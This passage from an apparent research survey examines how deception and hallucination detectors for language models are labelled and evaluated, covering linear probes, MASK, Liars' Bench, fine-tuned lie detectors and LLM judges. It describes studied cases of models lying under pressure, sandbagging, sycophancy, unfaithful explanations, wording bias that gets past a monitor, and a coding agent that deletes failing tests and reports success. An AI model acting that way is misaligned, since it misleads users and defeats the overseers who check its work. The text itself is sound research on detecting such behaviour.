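The first training set uses contrasting instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which builds on this method, describes the procedure. One prompt asks the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other asks it to pretend to be a dishonest one. The researchers prefill the same factual statement after both prompts, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal. They save the activations at each token except the last five, and train the probe to predict from them which prompt came before the statement.

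The two responses in each pair are identical, so nobody could assign these labels by reading the responses. A classifier would be right half the time if given only the response, but could be right every time if also given the prompt. A probe also has access to the prompt, through the activations. In the probe's training data, "deceptive" therefore means only that the model was processing a statement after an instruction to be dishonest.

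The second training set consists of short role-play scenarios in which, according to von Klinski and colleagues, a character has a clear incentive either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. The probe learns to distinguish honest replies from deceptive ones. These replies can differ in content, so the probe could learn something about the answer as well as the situation.

The test data came from Llama's own behaviour in situations such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. The probe distinguished honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it detected 95–99% of deceptive responses.

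The test situations were very different from plain statements about whales, so these scores are good evidence that labels inherited from simple conditions can train a probe that works elsewhere. But they don't show what the probe detects. If most of the deceptive responses in a test followed prompts that encouraged deception and most of the honest ones didn't, a probe that detected the encouragement would also score well.

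The AUROCs also depend on the test labels being right. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the model in the insider-trading test may only be playing a role. Chughtai also worked on the probe.

The reported detection rate at a fixed threshold was too high. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found an error in the code that set the threshold. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses at the same false-alarm rate. The AUROCs should be unaffected, because they don't depend on a fixed threshold.

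Later tests suggest that the prompt accounts for much of what these probes detect. Von Klinski and colleagues tested the instruction-trained and role-play-trained probes on the same Llama model with their role-play data. When each answer followed its own prompt, the instruction-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.862 and the role-play-trained probe 0.941. When true and false answers shared a character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer indicated the label, the scores fell to 0.438, which is worse than chance, and 0.819. The drop may have other causes, because true answers were now unlikely and went against the character's instructions. The role-play-trained probe still did fairly well, so it must have learned something beyond the difference between prompts.

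Natarajan and colleagues tested the instruction method on a smaller model, Gemma-2-9B. With the original pair of instructions, AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across ten deception datasets. They then trained 2,000 probes to see which training choices mattered. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive. But in the training data, an intent to deceive and an instruction to deceive always occur together, so the probes could be detecting either one.

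In one of their examples, the prompt told the model to act as a spokesperson for Boeing and protect its reputation, even if that meant leaving things out. Asked whether Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes, the model answered truthfully. The probe trained on the original instructions still flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies classified it correctly. This is a single case, but cases like it matter most because the prompt encourages deception and the response is honest.

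### When an inherited label is good enough

The main argument for inherited labels is that they save reading time. *Telling FIBS* uses a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, about three-quarters of them made by adding follow-up questions to existing datasets. Reading them all at a minute each would take one person about 2,700 hours. *Telling FIBS* instead filters the transcripts with judge models and estimates that 0.74% of the remaining labels are wrong. At that error rate, a perfect detector could still have a measured accuracy of about 99.3%.

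Traces of the condition remain after wrong labels are filtered out, but a careful design can break some of the links between those traces and the labels. *Telling FIBS* uses constructed transcripts in which the first answer and the answer to the follow-up question can each be honest or deceptive. The dataset includes all four combinations, so a probe can't predict the second label just by detecting whether the first answer was a lie.

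Inherited labels also make it easy to collect equal numbers of honest and deceptive responses. They are correct when the researcher wants to study the condition itself. For example, a company might want to know whether a customer has secretly told its model to deceive people. For that purpose, the label "told to lie" is correct for all 100 responses in the first group above, including the 15 true ones. But to measure how often the instruction works, somebody has to read the responses and find that 85 of them are false.

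Cooney and colleagues reduce one source of error in their dataset of prompted lies, without reading every response, by keeping only the questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. This should remove most of the mistakes in the honest group, like the 5 false responses in the example. It is less effective against the 15 true responses in the lying group, because a model that knows the answer can still give it when told to lie. They also use 64 different prompts to encourage honesty and 64 to encourage lying, so that a detector can't succeed by recognising one wording.

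*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) used both inherited labels and labels from reading for responses from the same model, Llama-3.1-70B. In the instructed set, the prompt told the model to answer honestly, to make something up or to leave something out, and each response inherited its label from that instruction. In the spontaneous set, the prompt gave the model only a reason to deceive. For example, the model was compiling a factory's safety log, and reporting an injury would lead to heavy fines. A judge model read and labelled these responses. It agreed with Luikham's hand ratings of 120 responses 85% of the time about made-up content and 82% about omissions.

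A probe trained and tested on the instructed set had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on honest and on deceptive responses) of 1.000, compared with 0.934 for the spontaneous set. This difference doesn't prove that instructed deception is easier to detect, because the judge's mistakes would lower even a perfect detector's score on the spontaneous set, and only the instructed set has an instruction that reveals the label.

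Comparing the probes on the spontaneous responses is more useful, because both are tested against the same labels. The best probe trained on inherited labels scored 0.893, only about 4 points below the one trained on the judge's labels. The 0.893 is probably slightly too high, since it is the best result from several combinations of tokens. The probe trained on spontaneous responses scored 0.980 on instructed ones. Luikham suggests that the judge's less tidy labels may have kept that probe from relying on features specific to its training setting.

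The probe trained on the instructed set's inherited labels did much worse when it also had to identify the kind of deception. It correctly classified every fabrication and omission in held-out instructed responses, but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions in spontaneous responses. It classified most of the remaining spontaneous cases as honest or as the wrong kind of deception.

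## Labels that depend on what the model believes

A pharmacist can look up the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen and label a model's advice about it "false" without knowing anything about the model. To label the same advice a lie, the pharmacist would have to know whether the model had the right answer and gave a wrong one anyway, and can't tell that from the text of the answer.

### False statements, mistakes, lies and deception

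*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates accuracy, which is whether the answer a model believes is true, from honesty, which is whether the answer it states matches the one it believes. A yes-or-no question therefore has four possible outcomes, because the model's belief can be true or false and its stated answer can match that belief or contradict it.

| | States the truth (S = T) | States a falsehood (S ≠ T) |
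|---|---|---|
| **Believes the truth (B = T)** | Honest and correct | Lie |
| **Believes a falsehood (B ≠ T)** | True, but not what the model believes | Honest mistake |

A fact-checker with the response and a reference answer can label everything in the right-hand column "false". Telling the lies from the mistakes in that column also requires B, a fact about the model that wrote the response. The bottom-left case can be a lie under Ren and colleagues' definition, but not under Cooney and colleagues' definition, which requires the statement to be false.

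This section uses "believes" as a practical shorthand. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, provided it answers related questions consistently. Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a model to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour.

Researchers disagree about whether a lie also requires an intent to mislead. Ren and colleagues include intent in their definition. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, define lying as generating statements the model believes are false. Liars' Bench, a collection of tests that Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released in 2025, uses the same definition. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in 2026, objects in its *aletheia retrospective* that this definition is too broad. In one Liars'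 Bench example, a model wrote that Ankara is in Turkey, said it would now give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then placed Ankara in Luxembourg. The dataset labels this response deceptive, although it would hardly mislead a reader. Sarcasm would also count as lying under this definition.

Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. To apply this label, a researcher needs evidence about the model's aims as well as its beliefs. Strategic deception doesn't require a false statement. A model that wanted a patient to take ibuprofen could truthfully reply that many people use it for back pain and leave out the warning.

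None of these labels transfers to a model that only reads the text. If a person writes that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, that person may have been lying, but a model that reads the sentence hasn't asserted anything. The same is true if a researcher prefills the sentence as the model's reply, because the researcher chose the words. A researcher can still test whether the sentence contradicts what the model believes, but the resulting label describes the model's knowledge and doesn't measure its honesty.

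### How MASK elicits beliefs

MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, contains 1,500 examples. Each is built around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt describes a situation in which telling the truth conflicts with another goal, and the model's response is used to determine its statement, S. To determine its belief, B, the researchers ask about the same proposition three times without the pressure. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, they also ask two indirect questions.

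A judge model then identifies the answer each response commits to, and ordinary code compares S with B. If the neutral answers are inconsistent or show no knowledge, the example is labeled "no belief" rather than a lie. A vague response under pressure counts as evasion, which is also separate from lying.

These rules affect the headline score, which is the share of examples without a lie. Among ten prominent models from early 2025, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Claude therefore scored 73.4% for honesty, but no model was explicitly honest on more than 46% of examples, so at least 27% of Claude's examples must have been evasions or cases with no belief.

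MASK also shows that labels for falsehood and labels for lying can give opposite trends. Across 27 models, training computation had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. A benchmark that measured only accuracy would have shown steady improvement. Part of the decline in honesty may come from the scoring, since larger models more often answered neutral prompts consistently, and only a model with a consistent belief can be marked as lying.

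Ren and colleagues checked the procedure in two ways. They labeled 150 examples themselves, and their labels agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, in a follow-up outside the role, whether each of its responses had been true, and its answers matched the labels in 83.6% of the clear cases.

Both checks leave important assumptions untested. One is that the belief found with neutral questions persists under pressure. The researchers avoided prompts that offer new evidence, because those might change the model's belief. They built an intent to mislead into the scenarios but didn't test for it in the responses. In one group of examples, the system prompt supplies the relevant facts, and there are no belief questions, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). The labels for these examples depend on the model believing the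 system prompt.

MASK's procedure closely resembles the one that Simhi and colleagues used for HK+ errors, where a model answers a question correctly after one prompt and wrongly after another. MASK classes such wrong answers as lies rather than errors, and the main difference between the procedures is that MASK's prompts contain a reason to lie. A contradiction between two contexts is good evidence that the model had the right answer available, but much weaker evidence about why it gave the wrong one.

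MASK can also miss lies, because it checks a single proposition. In one example from Smith and colleagues, a model acting as a church's assistant answered a visitor's question about rodents. It admitted that the staff knew about them, but made up the claims that the animals stayed well away from the sanctuary and that a pest control company was at work. MASK labelled the reply honest, because the proposition it checked was only that the staff knew. A judge that read whole transcripts often found lies in responses that MASK had labelled honest. Smith and colleagues consider this a smaller problem for comparing models' overall rates of lying, which was MASK's purpose, than for testing a detector on individual responses.

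### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues argue that deceptive behaviour isn't always strategic. They give the example of a stick insect, whose body misleads predators without the insect planning anything. Another is a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. It may have learned that whining gets the door open, with no thought of what its owner believes. For language models, they describe one that a researcher has trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. Even if the model answers other people correctly, it is probably producing a trained response to the name, not trying to make Alice believe anything.

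To tell a strategy from a habit, a researcher has to change the situation. If a dog keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, the whining is probably a habit. With a model, the researcher can edit the prompt to change what the other party knows, then check whether the answer changes in a way that would help deceive them.

Even when a model's behaviour is complicated, it isn't always clear whether the model is following a plan. Smith and colleagues describe a model that learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. That language could reflect either a plan to conceal the bias or a habit of writing harshly about some groups.

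Role-play makes the labels uncertain in a different way. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent who must tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but added stage directions about its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if writing a story. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, and most found MASK's prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher when asked who had probably written them. The plausibility question is leading, because a model may not consider whether a scene is real until asked, but the stage directions appeared without any such question.

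An apparent lie can also be an attempt to follow instructions. In an early version of a Liars' Bench test, the prompt contained a multiple-choice question about viruses, a statement that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and an instruction to reply with one letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would probably not have added that explanation, so Gemma may have answered wrongly because it found no other way to refuse in a one-letter reply.

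Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba. If Gemini still believed it was Gemini, "I am Qwen" would be a lie. But the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, whereas "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always ended a MASK role. This suggests that Gemini may have believed the claim. It might just have been obeying its system prompt, but the same instruction worked when the prompt told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen. So the wording of one line in a prompt may determine whether a response is a lie or a sincere mistake.

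Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for such changes of belief in the activations. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters and wrote false statements that each would have accepted. One of Darwin's was that light travels through a luminiferous aether. Truth probes scored these statements on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Fine-tuning the model on in-character answers raised the scores by only 0.05. When the researchers prefilled one of these claims and then objected that many experts disagreed, the model defended it 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true claims that the character would also have accepted. Prompts and in-context examples also changed what the model wrote, with little change in its truth scores.

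In these roles, a model can contradict what it otherwise treats as true without adopting the character's view. Changed beliefs are therefore a less likely explanation for ordinary character play, but that doesn't mean the model is lying, just as an actor isn't lying when speaking a character's lines. Other kinds of training had larger effects. Open Character Training trains a model on a written account of a character's outlook and on self-descriptions in that character's voice. It raised the scores by 0.124, and the model defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time. The scores rose more, by 0.28 for statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities, in a model with emergent misalignment, which is the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrow harmful data such as bad medical advice.

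Two models could therefore write the same false sentence but differ in how far they treat it as true. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, a concern that von Klinski and colleagues tested. When challenged, the model defended statements with high probe scores more often, but the correlation was only 0.21.

### Five proposed workarounds

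**Known falsehoods.** Researchers could try to detect any statement the model knows to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Examples are easier to collect, and Smith and colleagues suggest that such a detector could be part of a system for catching strategic deception. But the labels still depend on what the model believes. A model that gives wrong answers after a trigger might know they are wrong, or might have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether a line of fiction counts as false.

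Liars' Bench takes this approach, using some models that lie because of a prompt and others that lie because of training. According to Cooney and colleagues, it found that two kinds of detector had balanced accuracy close to chance in many settings: a probe of the type Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed, and a classifier that uses the pattern in a model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions asked after a suspected lie.

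In the Harm Pressure setting, a response counts as a lie if the model answers a question correctly in several harmless phrasings but incorrectly when the prompt makes the potential harm obvious. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for Llama 3.3 70B's responses. The checking model disagreed with the key for 13% of the responses labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. A faulty key doesn't always make the label wrong, since a model can lie about something it wrongly believes. If every disagreement did mean a wrong label, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of (0.87 + 0.66) / 2, or about 0.77. Errors on this scale would lower a good detector's measured accuracy, but they couldn't reduce a perfect detector's to chance, which is 0.5.

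Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and some state there that they are about to mislead the user. Smith and colleagues accept such a statement as fairly clear evidence of deception for current models. But a deceptive response without one would be labelled honest, so the labels can't be used to tell whether a detector finds deception or only talk of deception.

Cooney and colleagues' experiment shows both the benefit and the drawback. They trained 13 models to hide something, and kept only responses whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. One model, for example, reasoned that its user was female and chose feminine endings when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. A judge that could read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because of how the researchers had selected the responses. Probes of Goldowsky-Dill and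 colleagues' type had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, down from 0.85 on prompted lies. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so much of that drop probably comes from a badly placed threshold. Training was not the only cause, because these probes were again close to chance when the researchers used a prompt to produce the gender behaviour in a model without this training.

**Trained-in beliefs.** A researcher could instead train a model to hold a particular belief and lie about it, so that B is known in advance. But training shapes what a model writes, so the researcher still has to check that the model holds the belief. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence of belief in most of them. An earlier model that was meant to believe its user was female still assumed a male user 23% of the time in new situations. Cooney and colleagues' own versions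 acted on the intended gender in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with a newer one.

Asking the model isn't a dependable check either. Llama 3.3 70B, the basis for many of these trained models, falsely confessed to hidden traits on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions before it was trained to have them. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Both Smith and colleagues and Cooney and colleagues also point out a circularity. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it states means detecting a lie, so the test can include only lies that some method can already expose.

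In realistic tasks, a model's actions can reveal beliefs that a conversation doesn't. If a coding agent reads a log of failed tests, deletes those tests and then reports that everything passed, its actions are evidence that it knew about the failures. Smith and colleagues favour more work on such cases, but warn that realistic tasks allow more explanations for the same behaviour, including reflexes that training has rewarded. EleutherAI adds that deception in long tasks may consist of omissions or slanted reports, with no single false claim to label.

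A detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but nobody can confirm it without trustworthy examples of strategic deception to test on.

They also propose a way to avoid labelling individual statements. In a game where lying helps a player to win, researchers could give one of two equally skilled players a lie detector and see whether that player wins more often, which would be evidence that the detector is useful. The detector might still have learned a feature of the game, such as which role tends to lie in Werewolf, so the researchers would need to repeat the test with other games.

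### Training detectors on a model's own lies

Many earlier detectors were trained on lies that the model under study hadn't written. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested whether on-policy lies, which the model writes itself, would give better results. In work supported by Anthropic, they collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings.

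Some settings, including factual questions and role-play, came from MASK. Others tested sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. In one, a chess program was told in its prompt that it would be deleted if it played above a certain rating, and then had to choose between two moves. To elicit unfaithful explanations, the team gave a model examples in which a star marked the correct answer, then starred a wrong answer. If the model chose the starred answer and justified it on other grounds, the response was a candidate lie. The sycophancy settings tested whether a model would give up its stated belief to agree with a user.

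The first labels came from signals recorded during generation, such as whether an answer changed after a user expressed an opinion, but these turned out to be unreliable. Suppose that rewording a question changes 10% of a model's answers at random, and half of those changes favour the user's view. A rule that counts any change towards the user's view as sycophancy would label 5% of the responses sycophantic even if the opinion had no effect.

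The researchers therefore had GPT-5 review the candidates, with access to the correct answers and other records. The review changed about 25% of the labels. For self-sycophancy, where a model judges a message differently if it appears to be the model's own, the review changed 46%, close to the 50% expected if each label had been decided by a coin toss.

When a judge changes a label, the new label may still be wrong. To choose a judge, Hopkins and colleagues compared five models with one human annotator on five to ten examples in each of seven categories. GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on all ten examples of sycophancy, eight of ten factual lies and six of ten game responses. Eight out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The published comparison has no human labels for self-sycophancy, the category whose labels the judge changed the most.

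The instructions also told the judge not to infer intent. The judge was to label a response a lie if it conflicted with the evidence, or if the model denied an ability it clearly had. The final labels therefore record contradictions but can't show which were attempts to deceive.

Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to answer a question such as "Did you lie?" with a single letter. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on both halves, with equal numbers of lies and truthful responses. On the types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it levelled off at 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking the model without this training. Training for longer or on a wider mixture of lies did not close the gap.

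Detectors seemed to transfer between settings that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on models denying that they could make ASCII art (pictures built from text characters) also worked on the chess setting, where the model also appears less able than it is. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play, and those trained on other types almost never recognised sandbagging.

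A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning. It may just have interpreted the transcript the same way as GPT-5, which could see the transcript when it assigned the labels, so the score doesn't show that Qwen3-235B could inspect its own motives. Models of every size also did better when the question was about the AI in a transcript than when it was about themselves.

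The researchers offer three explanations for the failure to transfer. Two repeat Smith and colleagues' concerns that some of the labelled lies may be reflexes and that some prompts may have changed what the model believed. The third is that the model may not have access to what caused its answer. If the star influenced its choice but the process that writes the explanation has no information about this, the explanation is wrong but doesn't conceal anything. Training the model to confess in such cases means training it to report something it can't detect.

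Using the model's own responses thus did not solve the problems with the labels or with probe transfer. We know that the model wrote an on-policy response, but to label it a lie we also need to know what the model believed. The study reports no matched comparison of on-policy and off-policy lies, so it doesn't show that on-policy lies are no better. It also tested only fine-tuned models that answer in words, and probes might transfer differently in other models.

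### Detecting lies by checking facts

In Aletheia's Quest, a contest held in July 2026, 19 teams tried to detect lies told by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. The organisers' description, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), takes its definition of lying from Liars' Bench, which members of Cadenza Labs helped to write. A belief is established when the model consistently shows the relevant knowledge, including at times when it is under no pressure to lie.

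EleutherAI's best detector relied mainly on a judge, Qwen 3.5 9B, which was much smaller than the models it judged. The judge answered the user's question without seeing the tested model's reply. It then listed the factual claims in the reply and decided whether the reply was deceptive. Without access to the tested model's activations or output probabilities, this method had an average AUROC of 0.926 on the contest's validation data. Adding information from inside the tested model raised it to 0.945. Another team passed both scores on the last day. All these methods might score somewhat lower on new data, because teams could submit repeatedly and adjust their methods to the results.

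The judge succeeded as a lie detector even though it was largely checking facts. This can happen when the model can answer the questions, because the bottom row in the table of beliefs and statements above is then almost empty. Nearly every false statement is then a lie, so the labels for falsehood and lying coincide, just as truth and the required answer did in Jayabahu's trials with allies. They also coincide by design in Cooney and colleagues' prompted lies, which cover only questions that the model can answer. A test must include honest mistakes as well as lies to distinguish a lie detector from a fact-checker.

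EleutherAI also found that a judge can predict a belief-dependent label even when the reply is the same for every question. The researchers selected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it had always answered incorrectly. They paired all 120 with the same apology for not knowing the answer, and labelled it a lie for the 60 questions that Gemma could answer. Three judges from different model families distinguished the two sets of questions with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76.

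This is probably because language models learn from similar text and so tend to know the same things. The judge's own ability to answer the question predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82, better than its verdict on the reply did. When EleutherAI compared only questions on which a judge's knowledge was the same, the judges did no better than chance.

Probes weren't a reliable alternative. EleutherAI tested five linear probes on a wide range of deception datasets. Each did very well on some datasets but significantly worse than chance on at least one, giving honest responses higher deception scores than lies.

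## Labels assigned by a language-model judge

Many of the response labels in the studies so far came from language-model judges, because people don't have time to read hundreds of thousands of responses. A researcher writes one prompt that defines the label. A program then inserts each response into the prompt, along with the question and any source or reference answer, and saves the judge's verdict. For *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023) had GPT-4 label more than 200,000 texts this way for about $420.

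A judge reads the response, so it can detect when a model told to lie has told the truth. An inherited label would be wrong in that case. But judges misread some responses. Researchers usually have people label a sample to estimate how many, then use the judge on the rest. This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors, about as often, on the rest as on the sample.

Pangakis and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 27 labelling tasks from 11 social science datasets and compared its labels with the original human ones. F1 ranged from 0.06 to 0.97, with a median of 0.71. Two tasks on the same texts had F1 scores of 0.26 and 0.81, so good performance on one label did not reliably predict performance on another. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the performance of newer judges also varies considerably between bodies of text.

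### How the share of errors changes a judge's results

Base rates affect judges as they do other detectors. On TRIVIA+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 82% of the unsupported answers, and its published scores imply that it also flagged about 29% of the supported ones. According to the human labels, 18.4% of the large commercial model's answers were unsupported, compared with 42.6% of the answers from Mixtral, a smaller open-weight model.

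If the judge had the same two rates for both models, it would flag about 39% of the commercial model's answers (0.82 × 18.4% + 0.29 × 81.6%) and about 52% of Mixtral's. The measured gap would be 13 points instead of the real 24, and the commercial model's error rate would appear to be twice what it is. About 68% of the flags on Mixtral's answers would be right, but only 39% of those on the commercial model's. An evaluator who had checked the judge only on Mixtral would therefore overestimate how often its flags are right on the commercial model.

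Base rates can also make a judge seem to perform worse on a harder task when it doesn't. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues report that the judge's F1 fell from 0.71 for sources under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for sources over 5,000. But unsupported answers were also rarer with the long sources (27.8%, compared with 40.0%). If the judge's recall and false-alarm rate stayed at their overall values, that difference alone would lower F1 from about 0.73 to 0.64. Source length may therefore have had little effect on this judge.

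The two rates can change as well, with the author, the topic or the style of the text.

### Faithfulness and factual correctness

Whether a response counts as a hallucination can depend on the criterion. Suppose the question is what colour the sky is on a clear day, the reference answer is "Blue", and a model's response is "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean." Under reference faithfulness, a response is a hallucination if it makes any claim that the reference doesn't support, so this one fails because the reference doesn't mention cerulean. Under factual correctness, a response is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific claim that is false. The response passes this criterion because the extra detail is true.

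The example comes from *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, in which Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice affects a judge's labels. They had Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answer the same 300 questions from three public datasets. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, checking outside sources where the short reference wasn't enough, and marked 401 as hallucinations. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers, and agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.81.

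Seven judges then labelled the same answers with two prompts, one for each criterion. The table shows the total errors of five judges over all 900 answers, measured against the human labels. A false positive is an answer that the judge called a hallucination but the person didn't.

| Judge | False positives, faithfulness prompt | Misses, faithfulness prompt | False positives, factual prompt | Misses, factual prompt |
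|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 | 61 | 51 | 136 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 108 | 26 | 260 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers, and its kappa with the human labels on those answers was 0.02. Changing the prompt raised kappa to 0.62.

Many of GPT-5.4's 381 false positives on faithfulness may be correct judgments under the prompt, which instructed judges to treat the reference as the truth and ignore outside knowledge. Claude Opus 4.7 made far fewer false positives, perhaps because it applied that instruction less strictly. The study has no human labels for faithfulness, so it can't show which model followed the prompt better.

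The factual prompt was also longer, with a series of yes-or-no steps, which might have helped by itself. When Valjakka and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini, adding similar steps to the faithfulness prompt brought no detectable improvement, and a short version of the factual prompt did as well as the long one. In another test, they removed the additional details from answers, and the false-positive rate under the faithfulness prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Both results support their explanation that the judges were penalising true additions.

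Faithfulness is the right criterion for some tasks. TRIVIA+ tests whether a model keeps to a supplied article, so its annotators had to mark a claim as supported if the article backed it up, even if the claim was plainly false. If a benchmark is meant to measure factual correctness but the judge checks faithfulness, or the reverse, the mismatch can't be seen from the labels alone, because they are zeros and ones in both cases.

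A better definition didn't help every judge. With the factual prompt, Llama-3-8B missed 260 of the 401 hallucinations, and it missed the most in Mistral's answers. By the judge's labels, Mistral hallucinated in 12.7% of its answers, Llama in 20.7% and Gemma in 22.3%. The human labels gave the opposite order, with rates of 51.0%, 44.7% and 38.0%, so anyone who chose a model by the judge's labels would have picked the one that hallucinated most often.

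Even good judges did better on some models' answers than on others'. With the factual prompt, GPT-5.4's kappa was 0.78 on Llama's answers and 0.77 on Gemma's, but 0.62 on Mistral's. Mistral's answers were longer, which may be part of the reason.

### Testing a detector against a judge's labels

When researchers score a detector against a judge's labels, the judge's errors distort the score more if the detector makes the same errors. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues measured this on TRIVIA+ by scoring four detectors against both judge labels and human labels. The judge labels matched the human ones on 74.9% of answers.

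Two of the detectors were variations on the judge. The few-shot detector used the judge's prompt with three examples that the judge had got wrong. The prompt-optimised detector used a version of the few-shot prompt rewritten by an automatic tool. The other two were SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned Mistral-7B.

| Detector | F1, judge labels | F1, human labels | Accuracy, judge labels | Accuracy, human labels |
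|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 0.929 | 0.692 | 0.930 | 0.738 |
| Prompt-optimised | 0.912 | 0.670 | 0.913 | 0.718 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.763 | 0.675 | 0.747 | 0.757 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.708 | 0.663 | 0.685 | 0.727 |

All four detectors have a higher F1 against the judge's labels than against the human labels, but only the two detectors closely related to the judge also have a higher accuracy, by about 19 points each. For the other two, F1 probably rises because the judge flagged about 47% of answers and the human annotators about 35%. Flagging more answers tends to raise F1 by itself. The few-shot detector seems to beat the fine-tuned one by 22 points of F1 on the judge's labels, but its lead is 3 points on the human labels.

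Scoring the few-shot detector against these labels is circular, because the detector uses the same prompt, and apparently the same model, as the judge that assigned them. The score therefore mainly measures how closely two versions of a judge agree.

A short calculation shows the size of the effect. Let d be the detector's error rate, e the error rate of the labels, and b the share of items on which both are wrong. With only two possible labels, the detector and the label agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

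agreement = 1 − d − e + 2b

For the few-shot detector, d is 0.262, e is 0.251 and the agreement is 0.930, so b is about 0.22, meaning that the detector and the labels were both wrong on about 22% of answers. About 85% of the detector's mistakes were therefore counted as correct. If the two sets of errors had been unrelated, b would have been 0.262 × 0.251, or about 0.07, and the measured accuracy would have been 62%.

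Random label errors make any detector that is right more than half the time look worse than it is, but if they affect fewer than half the labels, a better detector still gets a higher expected score than a worse one. A detector's expected score is a(1 − 2e) + e, where a is its true accuracy and e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. When Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the few-shot detector's accuracy fell from 0.738 to 0.656, close to the 0.667 that the formula gives. Errors tied to particular items can change how detectors rank, because they can raise one detector's score and lower another's.

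But errors tied to particular items aren't always misleading. The team also made a version in which 15% of the labels came from individual annotators who had disagreed with the final verdict. No detector's F1 changed by more than 0.014. The team suggests that these answers were borderline and that the detectors erred on them in both directions. The largest distortion came from labels that had the same errors as the detectors.

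Judge labels did much less harm in training than in testing. The fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 0.643 on human test labels after training on judge labels, compared with 0.663 after training on human labels. A project that can collect only a few human labels has good reason to save them for the test set.

### Judges and text from their own models

Circularity can also arise between the judge and the model that wrote the response. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

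D = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

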